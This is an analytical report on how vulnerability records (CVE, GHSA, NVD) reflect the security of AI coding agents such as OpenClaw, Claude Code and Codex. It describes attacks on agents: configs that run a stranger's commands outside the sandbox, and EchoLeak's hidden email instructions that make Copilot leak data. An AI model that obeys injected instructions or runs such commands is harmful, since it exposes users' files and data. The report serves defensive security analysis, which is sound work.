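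Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a risk to open-source maintainers. A maintainer trusts a project's folder once. Months later, the maintainer switches to a stranger's proposed version of the project to review it. When Claude Code starts, it runs a command from the stranger's configuration without asking again. Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed" and that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also lets trust in a folder cover later content. Immersive Labs agrees that this fits Anthropic's threat model, but argues that trusting a project is different from trusting every change anyone proposes to it.

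Microsoft's documentation weakens the comparison with VS Code. As quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, it requires fresh confirmation when someone changes an MCP server's configuration, whatever the folder's status. In February 2026, Mindgard reported that three agents did not require this confirmation. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational" and Google as intended behaviour. Yet a similar weakness that researchers found in the code editor Cursor in 2025 received a CVE with a score of 7.2, and Cursor's developers released a fix within 13 days.

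OpenAI objected that repeated prompts would tire users until they approved everything. Mindgard answers that these configuration files seldom change, so most users would rarely see a prompt. Cursor's fix supports Mindgard's answer, since it shows at least one vendor found the control practical. An analyst should still check how approval works in the version in question. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers and the sessions that skip it. Adversa AI found that a project could approve its own servers through another settings file.

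### One Git setting and seven coding agents

A disclosure in September 2026 allows a more direct comparison, because several companies had to respond to nearly the same behaviour within a few weeks. The disclosure involved Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Git's `core.fsmonitor` setting names a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed, and a project's own configuration can supply that command. Many coding agents run Git in the background as soon as they open a folder, so they can run whatever command the folder's author put in that configuration.

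On 1 September the firm Manifold Security published eight such flaws in seven agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that the command runs outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. The model does not have to do anything. The attack is substantially limited because the victim must receive the project with its hidden `.git` folder intact, for instance in a zip file or on a shared drive. Git's ordinary `clone` command does not copy the hostile setting.

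The table combines The Hacker News' account with the vendor responses collected in paddo (2026), *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, and grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) is the source for the origin of the Hermes CVE.

| Agent | Vendor's response | CVE | Status on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Published its own records | Three | Fix available |
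| goose | Acknowledged the report | One | Fix available |
| Claude Code, at startup (Anthropic) | Duplicate of a same-day report | None listed | Fix available |
| Claude Code, cloud review (Anthropic) | Duplicate of an internal ticket | None listed | Still open |
| Cursor | Duplicate | None listed | Fix available |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted the report | None listed | Still open |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Duplicate of a report closed as "informative" | None listed | Still open |
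| Hermes Agent (Nous Research) | No assessment after six contacts | One, from the security firm VulnCheck | Still open |

Vendors close a report as "duplicate" when they already had a report of the problem, whether or not they consider it a vulnerability. Both Anthropic and Cursor fixed flaws after closing reports as duplicates. Companies use "informative" for reports that they consider worth knowing about but not a vulnerability. On this evidence, only xAI had decided that an agent running a stranger's command was not a vulnerability.

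Anthropic's handling of the startup flaw fits its position on the trust prompt. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* described how an earlier version ran a command from the same Git setting before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic changed the startup sequence in version 2.0.34 and fixed a related problem by 2.0.71. Manifold found that version 2.1.193 again ran the command before the prompt, and Anthropic fixed this too. If the command had run after the prompt, Anthropic could have called it intended behaviour, as it did with the MCP servers.

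It is less clear whether Hermes Agent's behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Its policy permits a great deal on the default setup, where commands run directly on the user's machine. But the policy also counts behaviour that violates "reasonable operator expectations" as a vulnerability, and few people expect opening a folder to run a stranger's program. Nous Research had not answered by the time Manifold published, and VulnCheck assigned a CVE without an answer from the company.

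A vendor can accept a flaw and still leave its severity unclear. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) gives the `core.fsmonitor` flaw in Codex a severity score of 7.3, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) gives a closely related flaw in the desktop version 9.8. Both flaws let a project prepared by an attacker run the attacker's program with the user's privileges. A score of 9.8 normally implies that the victim doesn't have to do anything, but the desktop record describes a user opening the attacker's project.

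The disclosure also gives the critics an example of how CVE counts mislead. Ranking these agents by the CVEs in the table would put Codex last, although OpenAI had released fixes and described the danger plainly. It would count nothing against Grok Build, which still ran the attacker's command.

### Would the intended user face the excluded attack?

For each attack that a trust model excludes, an analyst can ask whether the intended user would face it. This doesn't require settling what "vulnerability" should mean, and is more useful than trying to.

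OpenClaw's exclusion of hostile users on a shared Gateway passes this test for someone who runs the agent alone, because no other user can attack them. A company that wants one agent for hundreds of employees would face the attack, but the documentation warns against that setup. Anthropic's exclusion of later changes to a trusted folder matters little to a programmer who works alone on private code, but it regularly affects maintainers who review strangers' contributions, and they are clearly among a coding agent's intended users.

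The exclusion of prompt injection fails the test for most personal agents. People install OpenClaw so that it can read messages and web pages for them, and other people write those messages and pages. A shortage of advisories about injected instructions is therefore not evidence that OpenClaw resists them. The analyst has to judge that risk from the default settings. With no sandbox and no approval step, little besides the model's resistance to injection protects the owner's files from a malicious page.

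Under Hermes Agent's policy, much of this would be the user's responsibility. The policy requires a sandbox around the whole program when the agent reads the open web or incoming email, and using the default setup for such material falls outside its "supported security posture". That includes someone who installs Hermes Agent, leaves the settings alone and asks it to look something up online.

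## How do vulnerability records come about, and what do they leave out?

Once a developer accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, several organisations may record it, each in its own list. An analyst who searches only one list can miss flaws that appear on another. A search can also find nothing because nobody recorded the flaw.

### From a private report to a scanner alert

Suppose a researcher finds a way past OpenClaw's sender check and reports it privately on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, the project's maintainers then normally open a draft advisory, discuss the flaw with the researcher in private, and write a fix in a temporary private copy of the code. When the fixed version is out, they publish the advisory under its GHSA number. They can edit it later, and the public sees only the current text, so an analyst who relies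 on an advisory should save a dated copy.

Publishing an advisory does not automatically create a CVE, which is an entry in the shared international list of vulnerabilities. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one. Many software companies are CNAs for their own products, and GitHub is one for projects it hosts. A maintainer can request a CVE from GitHub while drafting the advisory, and the request is usually reviewed within 72 hours. According to GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE*, the company's security staff check that the request follows the rules and write a short summary of the flaw. GitHub publishes the CVE once the advisory is public.

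If the maintainers never request a CVE, another CNA may assign one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first opportunity to assign it to the CNA whose remit best fits the product, which is often the developer. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another CNA to assign the CVE. A developer that is a CNA can therefore delay a CVE for a public flaw but cannot veto it.

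The rules also limit a developer's power to decide that a flaw is not a vulnerability. CNAs should normally accept a developer's conclusion that a vulnerability exists, but the rules have no matching provision for a conclusion that none exists. CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities unless they are consistently well documented and widely known. OpenClaw documents that commands run without approval by default, so a CNA could use that exception to leave the default off the CVE list.

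A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in English, and link to a public source. It must also give the type of flaw, unless the CNA cannot yet determine it. The rules recommend naming the fixed version, but they require neither that nor a severity score. No second organisation has to approve a record before publication, though anyone can dispute it afterwards.

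Meanwhile, GitHub staff review the maintainers' advisory for the GitHub Advisory Database, which can take another 72 hours. They add it if the software is distributed through a package system that GitHub supports, such as npm, which OpenClaw's developers use. According to GitHub's *Global security advisories*, reviewers check whether the advisory is valid, has a full description and names the right package. GitHub may then alert the owners of software projects that depend on the package through its Dependabot service. Someone who has only installed OpenClaw on a laptop has no such project, so they get no alert.

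The CVE record also goes to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST. NVD analysts can add a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products in a standard format. A typical company scanner inventories the software on the company's machines and compares it with lists like these. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, warn that most such tools rely heavily on CVE identifiers, so flaws without one may never appear in a company's reports. A clean scan may mean that an agent has no known flaws, that its flaws have no CVE, or that the scanner did not recognise the product.

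### Who wrote what in CVE-2026-28464

CVE-2026-28464 describes a flaw in OpenClaw's hooks, which let other programs trigger the agent over a network if they supply a secret token. Older versions checked the token with an ordinary text comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character and so take very slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. By timing many guesses, an attacker could in principle work out the token piece by piece.

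GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows the full record and who wrote each part. The table lists the fields that matter most to an analyst.

| Field | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | All before 2026.2.12 | VulnCheck |
| Type of weakness | Observable timing discrepancy | VulnCheck |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 8.2, High | VulnCheck |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 5.9, Medium | VulnCheck |
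| Second severity, CVSS 3.1 | 7.5, High | NVD |
| Known exploitation | None, as of 9 March 2026 | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| References | The GHSA, the code change and VulnCheck's own notice | VulnCheck |
| Dates | Flaw public 15 February, identifier reserved 27 February, record published 5 March | VulnCheck and the CVE system |

VulnCheck, a security firm and CNA, wrote most of the record. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the linked advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-JMM5-FVH5-GF4P* (2026), which adds that normal variation in network delays can make the timing differences hard to measure. The CVE description leaves this out, so someone who reads only the description will probably think the attack is easier than it is.

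The qualification also helps explain the scores. Under CVSS 3.1, VulnCheck and the NVD agreed on every property of the flaw except attack complexity. VulnCheck rated it high, which gave a score of 5.9, and the NVD rated it low, which gave 7.5. The maintainers' account supports VulnCheck's rating, so 5.9 is the better CVSS 3.1 score. VulnCheck's 8.2 also uses high attack complexity but was calculated with a different version of CVSS.

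An analyst should also check whether another record covers the same flaw. GCVE (2026) has a near-identical description under CVE-2026-28475. That record links to the same code change as the first, but it lists a different reporter and fixed version and has an NVD score of only 3.7.

The confusion seems to start in the advisory behind the second record, GCVE's *GHSA-47Q7-97XP-M272* (2026). Its title is about secrets that OpenClaw could write to disk, but its body describes the token flaw and credits the person who reported the flaw in the first record. The maintainers may have pasted the wrong text into an advisory for a different flaw, and VulnCheck may then have written its record from that text. In that case, the token flaw has two CVEs, although the rules allow only one, and the flaw in the title may have none. The database marks the advisory as reviewed by GitHub, so GitHub's review missed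 the mismatch.

Reviewers do find some duplicates. GitLab's *GHSA-8mr2-f9wf-hcfq* (2026) is an OpenClaw advisory from 21 March about reuse of a login token. It is now marked as a duplicate and withdrawn. Anyone who downloaded the list before the withdrawal would have counted that flaw twice.

### VulnCheck's request for 170 advisories

VulnCheck became involved in these records through a dispute in early 2026. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that OpenClaw published over 200 advisories within about three weeks of going viral. Many had no CVE. VulnCheck listed 170 of these and asked a CVE Program working group to let it handle them.

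VulnCheck used a procedure called "Dibs", in which a CNA announces that it will look into a vulnerability and possibly assign a CVE. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe Dibs as an experimental way to decide who will act when a prominent public flaw has no CVE and several CNAs are waiting for each other. By November 2025, CNAs had used it a little over ten times. VulnCheck was now using it for 170 flaws in a single request.

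VulnCheck had a commercial reason to ask, since its customers wanted to know about these flaws. It also argued that the CVEs should exist before attackers developed ways to exploit the flaws. The firm had first approached two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not respond, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, objected that Dibs was for identifying a particular vulnerability, and that a large number of advisories did not justify using it to label a supplier "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the matter closed without a bulk assignment.

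Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE was being pedantic, since somebody had volunteered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL, asked why anyone needed a CVE for a flaw that already had a public, documented GHSA. He would rather treat several sources as equals than depend on one central list. Leonardo Lanzi, head of the Italian response team GARR-CERT, agreed that a single list creates a single point of failure.

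Bressers did not really dispute this as a long-term aim, but he argued that many organisations still disregard anything without a CVE. Dulaunoy is mostly right about analysts who read advisories, because the GHSA for the token flaw is more informative than the CVE description. But Bressers is right about companies that depend on an automated scanner, which may never check the GHSA.

The duplicate CVE also makes MITRE's insistence on individual flaws look more reasonable. VulnCheck reserved the two identifiers within two minutes of each other on 27 February and published the records within ten seconds of each other on 5 March. This suggests it was processing advisories in batches, where a mismatched title would be easy to overlook.

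VulnCheck has kept assigning CVEs to OpenClaw flaws through the ordinary process. GCVE (2026) shows that VulnCheck also wrote the record for CVE-2026-53833, which concerns versions before 2026.4.29, and updated it in October. OpenClaw now has several hundred CVE records, so many of the early advisories have presumably received one. An analyst would have to match the original 170 advisories to CVE records individually to find out how many still lack one.

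*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May. Its researchers searched the OSV database for the code change that fixed each flaw, but could not find it for 130 advisories (about 22%). An analyst can still learn from such an advisory that the developers consider the flaw fixed, but cannot easily check how they fixed it.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 629 OpenClaw advisories had passed GitHub's review by 23 September, more than for any other project. The machine-learning library TensorFlow was second with 421. The figure of 602 came from OpenClaw's own page and the 629 from GitHub's central database, so the difference between them does not show how many advisories OpenClaw published over the summer.

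### NIST stops analysing every CVE

Even a flaw with a CVE may now have a less detailed NVD entry than it would have had a year ago. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores and product lists, a process it calls enrichment. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but did not keep up with submissions.

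Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to CVEs that meet at least one of three criteria, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists:

- CISA has put the flaw in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.
- The US federal government uses the affected software.
- The software counts as critical under a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity.

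Every other CVE still gets an NVD entry, but NIST labels it "Not Scheduled" for enrichment. NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs published in the NVD before 1 March 2026 into this category. OpenClaw's first months fall before that date, so any OpenClaw CVEs from that time that NIST had not yet enriched may remain unenriched.

A CVE marked "Not Scheduled" can still be serious. According to the NVD, the label means that the CVE may fall outside its scope or may not have been a priority. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and that a low-priority CVE can have a significant impact on the systems it affects. Users can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will schedule as resources allow.

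The change especially affects searches for agent software because a new agent may meet none of the criteria. If the NVD entry has no product list, product searches and scanners that depend on the list can miss the CVE. The CNA can supply the list instead, as VulnCheck did for CVE-2026-28464, but the quality of the record then depends largely on the CNA. Analysts should also search the text of CVE records for the agent's name and check the project's own advisories. They should record a missing NVD score as "not scored by the NVD", never as a low score.

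NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already provided one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it will still do so if it thinks the CNA's score does not fit the vulnerability. For the token flaw, the NVD's score was the less convincing of the two, but the difference between them showed which property to check. An analyst with only one score has to check the stated properties without that hint.

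### Why 8% is a misleading figure for OpenClaw

GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in its database (8.2%) by 21 August 2025, according to Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*. The other 265,041 could not trigger a Dependabot alert.

All 265,041 unreviewed entries in the study came from the NVD rather than from advisories that maintainers had published on GitHub. GitHub copies NVD entries into its database automatically, and they cover all kinds of software, much of it outside the package systems that GitHub supports. This suggests that the advisories OpenClaw publishes are less likely to go unreviewed than the overall rate of about 92% would imply.

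For maintainers' advisories published after June 2022, GitHub completed 95.4% of its reviews within five days, compared with 78.2% for advisories from the NVD. These percentages exclude advisories that GitHub never reviewed, so they don't show what share of all advisories it reviews.

The zero for maintainers' advisories also needs careful interpretation, because GitHub adds a maintainer's advisory to the central database only after reviewing it. An advisory that is still waiting for review, or that concerns an unsupported package system, is missing from the database rather than listed as "unreviewed". Gooding describes a tracker, built by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, that includes advisories published on OpenClaw's own page but not yet in the central database. The project's page is therefore the better place to start for an open-source agent.

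Gooding also cites a 2024 estimate from the University of California, Irvine, that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear its unreviewed entries. The estimate assumes that GitHub intends to review all of them. According to Segal and colleagues' study of the review process, some entries are waiting for review, but others stay unreviewed because they concern unsupported packages or do not describe valid vulnerabilities.

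### Products that change their names

Even when a set of records is complete, a search for the wrong name can miss some of them. Some of OpenClaw's records use its two earlier names. The aggregator page *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities* lists ten CVEs under "clawdbot", the project's original name. An analyst who searches a product list only for "openclaw" could miss all ten.

Old installations have the reverse problem. The record for the token flaw lists the npm package `openclaw`, but the developers previously distributed the software as `clawdbot`. A scanner that finds a copy installed as `clawdbot` may not match it to the record, even if the copy contains the flaw. The owners of these copies most need the warning because they have gone a long time without updating.

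A tracker page on cnb.cool (2026) recommends searching for `openclaw`, `clawdbot`, `moltbot` and `clawhub` (OpenClaw's site for sharing skills), and for the package identifiers `pkg:npm/openclaw` and `pkg:npm/clawdbot`. An analyst can compile a similar list for any agent from its release history and include it in the assessment so that others can repeat the search.

### Flaws fixed without notice

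The CVE list also omits flaws that developers find internally and fix without telling anyone. The CVE Program does not impose a disclosure policy on its members. Its rules only recommend that a CNA disclose a vulnerability and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the developer need to act on it or assess the risk. The rules also forbid a CNA to assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or is expected to disclose.

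Sometimes a flaw becomes public only because an outsider reports it. The accounts of Manifold Security's Git disclosure list no CVE for the startup flaws in Claude Code and Cursor, so someone who searched only the CVE list could have missed both.

But a developer may accept reports only from researchers who agree not to publish without permission. Since August 2026, a CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that would prevent its assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't gives up its right to decide first whether to assign the CVE, and the researcher can ask another CNA. This rule helps researchers who want to publish, but it doesn't affect flaws that the developer's own staff find.

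A quiet fix in an open-source project leaves some trace, because anyone can read the changed code. A closed product's release notes may contain only a line such as "security improvements", so an analyst cannot tell what was wrong or which versions had the flaw. Finding no vulnerability records for a closed agent therefore doesn't show that it has had no vulnerabilities.

### Hosted services

The developer of a hosted agent can usually fix a flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. This removes one of the two reasons the rules give for recommending disclosure, unless customers need to assess whether the flaw exposed their data. Many developers will see little benefit in publishing a record that mainly embarrasses them.

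Hosted services can receive CVEs, and the rules forbid CNAs from refusing one solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. When a flaw affects only hosted products, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which analysts can search for.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in a hosted service that did get a record. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and leak private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and published the CVE in June 2025, although customers had nothing to install.

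An OpenClaw user can compare the installed version with the affected versions listed in a record and update if necessary. A Copilot customer has no version to check, but can learn from the EchoLeak record what kind of attack once worked, ask Microsoft whether it affected their data, and see that Microsoft has published at least one serious flaw in a hosted product. Because Microsoft has done so, a lack of newer records is slightly more reassuring for Copilot than for a hosted agent whose developer has never published any. In that developer's case, an analyst cannot tell whether the product has had no serious flaws or the developer has a policy of not publishing them.

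## What does a large number of advisories say about an agent?

OpenClaw's developers had published 535 advisories by 30 April 2026, while some developers of hosted agents publish no vulnerability records. A total that large shows that the agent has had many flaws, but an analyst cannot tell from it how many remain or whether an agent with 20 advisories is safer.

Dividing the number of CVE records by a product's age measures how fast people published records, which is different from how often the software failed. People still treat such totals as verdicts on the software. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* divides 433 CVE records by OpenClaw's age to get "roughly 2.6402439 security failures per day", and asks whether any software has ever been this bad.

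### The 470-advisory study

Suwansathit and colleagues studied the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They assigned each advisory to one of ten components by where the flaw occurs, and marked at which of six attack stages an attacker could exploit each component. Five of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The sixth, "context manipulation", covers attacks that change what the model treats as true without running any code.

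The researchers read the code changes that fixed some of the flaws to help explain them. The paper doesn't say who classified the advisories or whether a second person checked the results. It also assigns each advisory to only one component, although many of these flaws involve two. Another team could reasonably arrive at somewhat different totals.

The advisories came in three waves: 73 up to 16 February, 150 in the rest of February, and 247 from March to mid-April. The last wave is the largest mainly because it lasted longest. The waves averaged about 4, 12 and 5 advisories per day, so the pace peaked in late February and then fell by more than half.

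The advisories seem to have come from many people searching separately, though the paper calls the first wave a "coordinated" audit and one of its tables describes a later total of 190 the same way. AISLE checked who had reported the 73 advisories public in mid-February and credited 15 to itself, between four and nine to each of five other contributors, and 31 to everyone else. The difference matters because separate searches, unlike a coordinated audit, have no defined scope or known amount of effort.

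By April, the Gateway had 121 advisories and the channel adapters had 119, together just over half of the total. The Gateway also had the most advisories rated Critical or High, with 54. These made up 45% of its advisories, compared with 41% (16 of 39) for the sandbox, so a typical Gateway flaw was hardly more serious than a typical sandbox flaw. The adapters' total covers 15 messaging platforms, an average of about eight advisories per platform.

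### Shares and counts

Suwansathit and colleagues give figures for two dates. The last column of this table, calculated from those figures, shows where the 280 advisories added in between belong.

| Component | February | April | Share of the 280 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | 28.9% |
| Channel adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | 30.0% |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | 11.1% |
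| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | 10.4% |
| Sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | 7.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | 7.5% |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | 2.1% |
| Three others | 0 | 6 (1.3%) | 2.1% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

Advisories about the command policy, the component that decides whether the agent may run a given command, rose from 46 to 77. Their share of all advisories fell from 24.2% to 16.4% because the total grew by 147%, while the command policy's count grew by 67%. The smaller share is therefore not evidence that the developers had largely fixed the component.

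The higher count doesn't show that the command policy got worse, either. An advisory from March can describe code that the developers wrote in January, so the extra 31 may describe old flaws that nobody had noticed. An analyst would need to know when each flaw entered the software to tell whether new code was worse than old code.

The counts in this comparison are better to quote than those in the paper's detailed sections, which still use February's figures. Those sections give 35 advisories for the channel adapters, 40 for the Gateway and 7 for plugins and skills, but the April totals are 119, 121 and 28. The section on tool dispatch gives 57, which matches neither date because it adds the sandbox's 17 advisories to February's 40.

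### More flaws, more searching or readier publication

Three things can raise the number of advisories: the software has more flaws, people find a larger share of them, or the developers publish a larger share of what people find. Geer, in *For Good Measure*, a column on security measurement, uses a chain of this kind that runs from lines of code to the exploits people hear about. For advisories, a shorter one is enough:

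published advisories = flaws × share found × share published

Suppose agent A has 200 flaws, researchers find 60% of them, and the developers publish advisories for 90% of those, which makes 108 advisories. Agent B has 400 flaws, but researchers find only 20% of them and the developers publish advisories for half of those, which makes 40. Agent B has twice as many flaws as agent A but well under half as many advisories.

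There is good evidence that people have searched OpenClaw heavily for flaws. AISLE found 15 in about two weeks with an autonomous AI system. If the company had chosen another project, OpenClaw's count in mid-February might have been 58 instead of 73, and its code would have been no better. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger calls it the most-watched AI agent project in the world and says that every CVE against it is "a career trophy". A developer has an obvious motive to blame the count on attention, but AISLE was also advertising the flaws it found in OpenClaw as an achievement.

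More searching for vulnerabilities raises the advisory counts of mature software too. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. Willison notes that version 19 of the PostgreSQL database came out two months later than usual, mainly because its developers had to deal with so many AI-reported issues. PostgreSQL is decades old, so these reports more likely reflect increased searching than a sudden decline in the quality of its code.

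OpenClaw's developers have also published how many reports they turn down. From 10 January to 30 April, they received 1,309 reports, published 535 (41%) and closed 746 as invalid. GitHub's interface calls all 1,309 "advisories", so a reader could mistakenly count more than twice as many as were published. Of the 109 reports rated "critical", the developers published 14. If a broader trust model had led them to accept a quarter of the reports they closed as invalid, the published total would have been about 720 for the same code.

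When many advisories are published at once, it can look as if the software suddenly developed many flaws. One company counted 23 new OpenClaw vulnerabilities on 19 February. The maintainers most likely cleared a backlog that day, since the software surely did not acquire 23 flaws at once.

OpenClaw probably did have more flaws to begin with, but this is harder to show. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from spring 2026, Steinberger said the five-month-old project had about 30,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from nearly 2,000 contributors. Software that grows this fast is likely to contain many mistakes. The 535 advisories are also a minimum count of its flaws, because the developer accepted that many as real within a few months despite using narrow criteria.

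A falling count is just as ambiguous. In a blog post, Steinberger attributes a drop in reports to the team's work hardening the system. That may be right, but reports would also fall if researchers had found the easy flaws or moved on to a newer agent.

### OpenClaw, LangChain and Ollama

Comparing projects makes these problems worse. In *Dangerous by Default* (2026), the training company SecDim compares OpenClaw with LangChain, a framework for building agents, and Ollama, a program for running language models locally. SecDim reports about 20 CVEs for LangChain since October 2022 and about 15 for Ollama since November 2023, or roughly 0.5 a month each. For OpenClaw, it reports 104 advisories, 28 of them with CVEs, in 18 days of February 2026. It concludes that LangChain's rate is 200 times lower and that "the difference is design, not attention".

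The 200 comes from mismatched numbers. SecDim counts advisories for OpenClaw and CVEs for the other two. If it had used OpenClaw's 28 CVEs, the rate would have been about 47 a month, about 95 times LangChain's. SecDim also compares OpenClaw's busiest weeks with the other projects' lifetime averages. OpenClaw was about three months old by then, so its lifetime average was about 9 CVEs a month, about 20 times LangChain's.

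But 20 is too low, because most of OpenClaw's advisories had no CVE yet. Flyingpenguin later counted 433 CVE records in five months, or nearly 90 a month, which raises the ratio back above 170. Much of that increase came from people assigning CVEs to flaws that were already public.

The number of advisories depends on who counts them. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports that public trackers listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories within about five months of its breakthrough, and that some vendors' tallies were larger. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 in two and a half months. If an analyst takes one project's total from a tracker and another's from the developer's own page, the comparison partly reflects differences in how the two sources count.

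SecDim rules out attention as the explanation because LangChain was also very popular and grew very quickly. However, LangChain's early growth came in 2022 and 2023, before a security company could use an autonomous AI system to find 15 confirmed flaws in a new project in two weeks. Popularity is also a poor measure of how much people searched for flaws, and SecDim offers no evidence of how many people examined each project or for how long.

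The rest of SecDim's comparison is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the number of advisories. LangChain's worst flaws were in optional features. Ollama has no shell and stores no user tokens, so SecDim considers a stolen model or a crash the worst outcome there. A serious flaw in OpenClaw can give an attacker a shell on the owner's machine and access to the owner's email and files.

### Which denominator would be fair?

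Dividing the number of advisories by the size of the code is an improvement, since a larger program has more places for mistakes, but it corrects only for size. Dividing by popularity is worse, because advisories per GitHub star can fall simply because more people like the software. OpenClaw had 200,000 stars in mid-February and, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), about 388,000 by late August.

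Commits measure activity, but they vary greatly in size. Steinberger's spring figures of about 469 published advisories and 30,000 commits give 16 advisories per thousand commits. OpenClaw had over 80,000 commits by late August and 629 GitHub-reviewed advisories by 23 September, which gives about 8 per thousand. The rate halved, perhaps because new code was safer, but contributors splitting their work into smaller commits could also explain the drop.

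The best way to compare two projects' advisory counts would be to divide each by the effort spent searching for vulnerabilities, measured in hours or computing used by people of similar skill. Outsiders rarely have that information, but an analyst could equalize the effort in a new search by running the same scanner with the same budget over the source code of two agents and having one person check the results.

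Even then, the scanner may find a larger share of the flaws in one project than in the other. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how many of 95 known vulnerabilities ten small AI models could find again when given the relevant files. The median model found 81% of those in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, and Ollama is written in Go, so the same scan's detection rate might differ between them.

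### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

For a user, the flaws that remain matter more than those already fixed. Estimating how many remain is similar to estimating how many fish are in a lake, which ecologists do with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish.

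Geer (2015) considered using capture-recapture to find out whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each fix noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if vulnerabilities are sparse, but hardly does if they are dense. Geer traces the method's use on software to a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who wanted to know how many design errors several parallel reviews had all missed.

Suppose two teams independently examine the same version of an agent. One finds *n*₁ = 40 flaws, the other finds *n*₂ = 30, and *m* = 12 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is

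N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 100, because it found 30. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

With numbers this small, chance has a large effect. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, is

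N = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

and it gives about 97. The usual approximation puts the 95% range at roughly 65 to 129, and that is if every assumption holds.

One assumption is that each finding is real and that the analyst can recognise the same flaw on both lists. If 10 of the second team's 30 findings were false, the correct calculation would be 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67. False findings raise the estimate because the other team is unlikely to have them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same effect in ecology, where errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. OpenClaw's developers closed more than half of all reports as invalid, so an estimate from raw reports would be far too high.

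The code must also stay the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the method as suitable for a static codebase but of doubtful value where developers change the code quickly. If developers fix half of the first team's findings before the second team examines the code, the second team cannot find those again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows.

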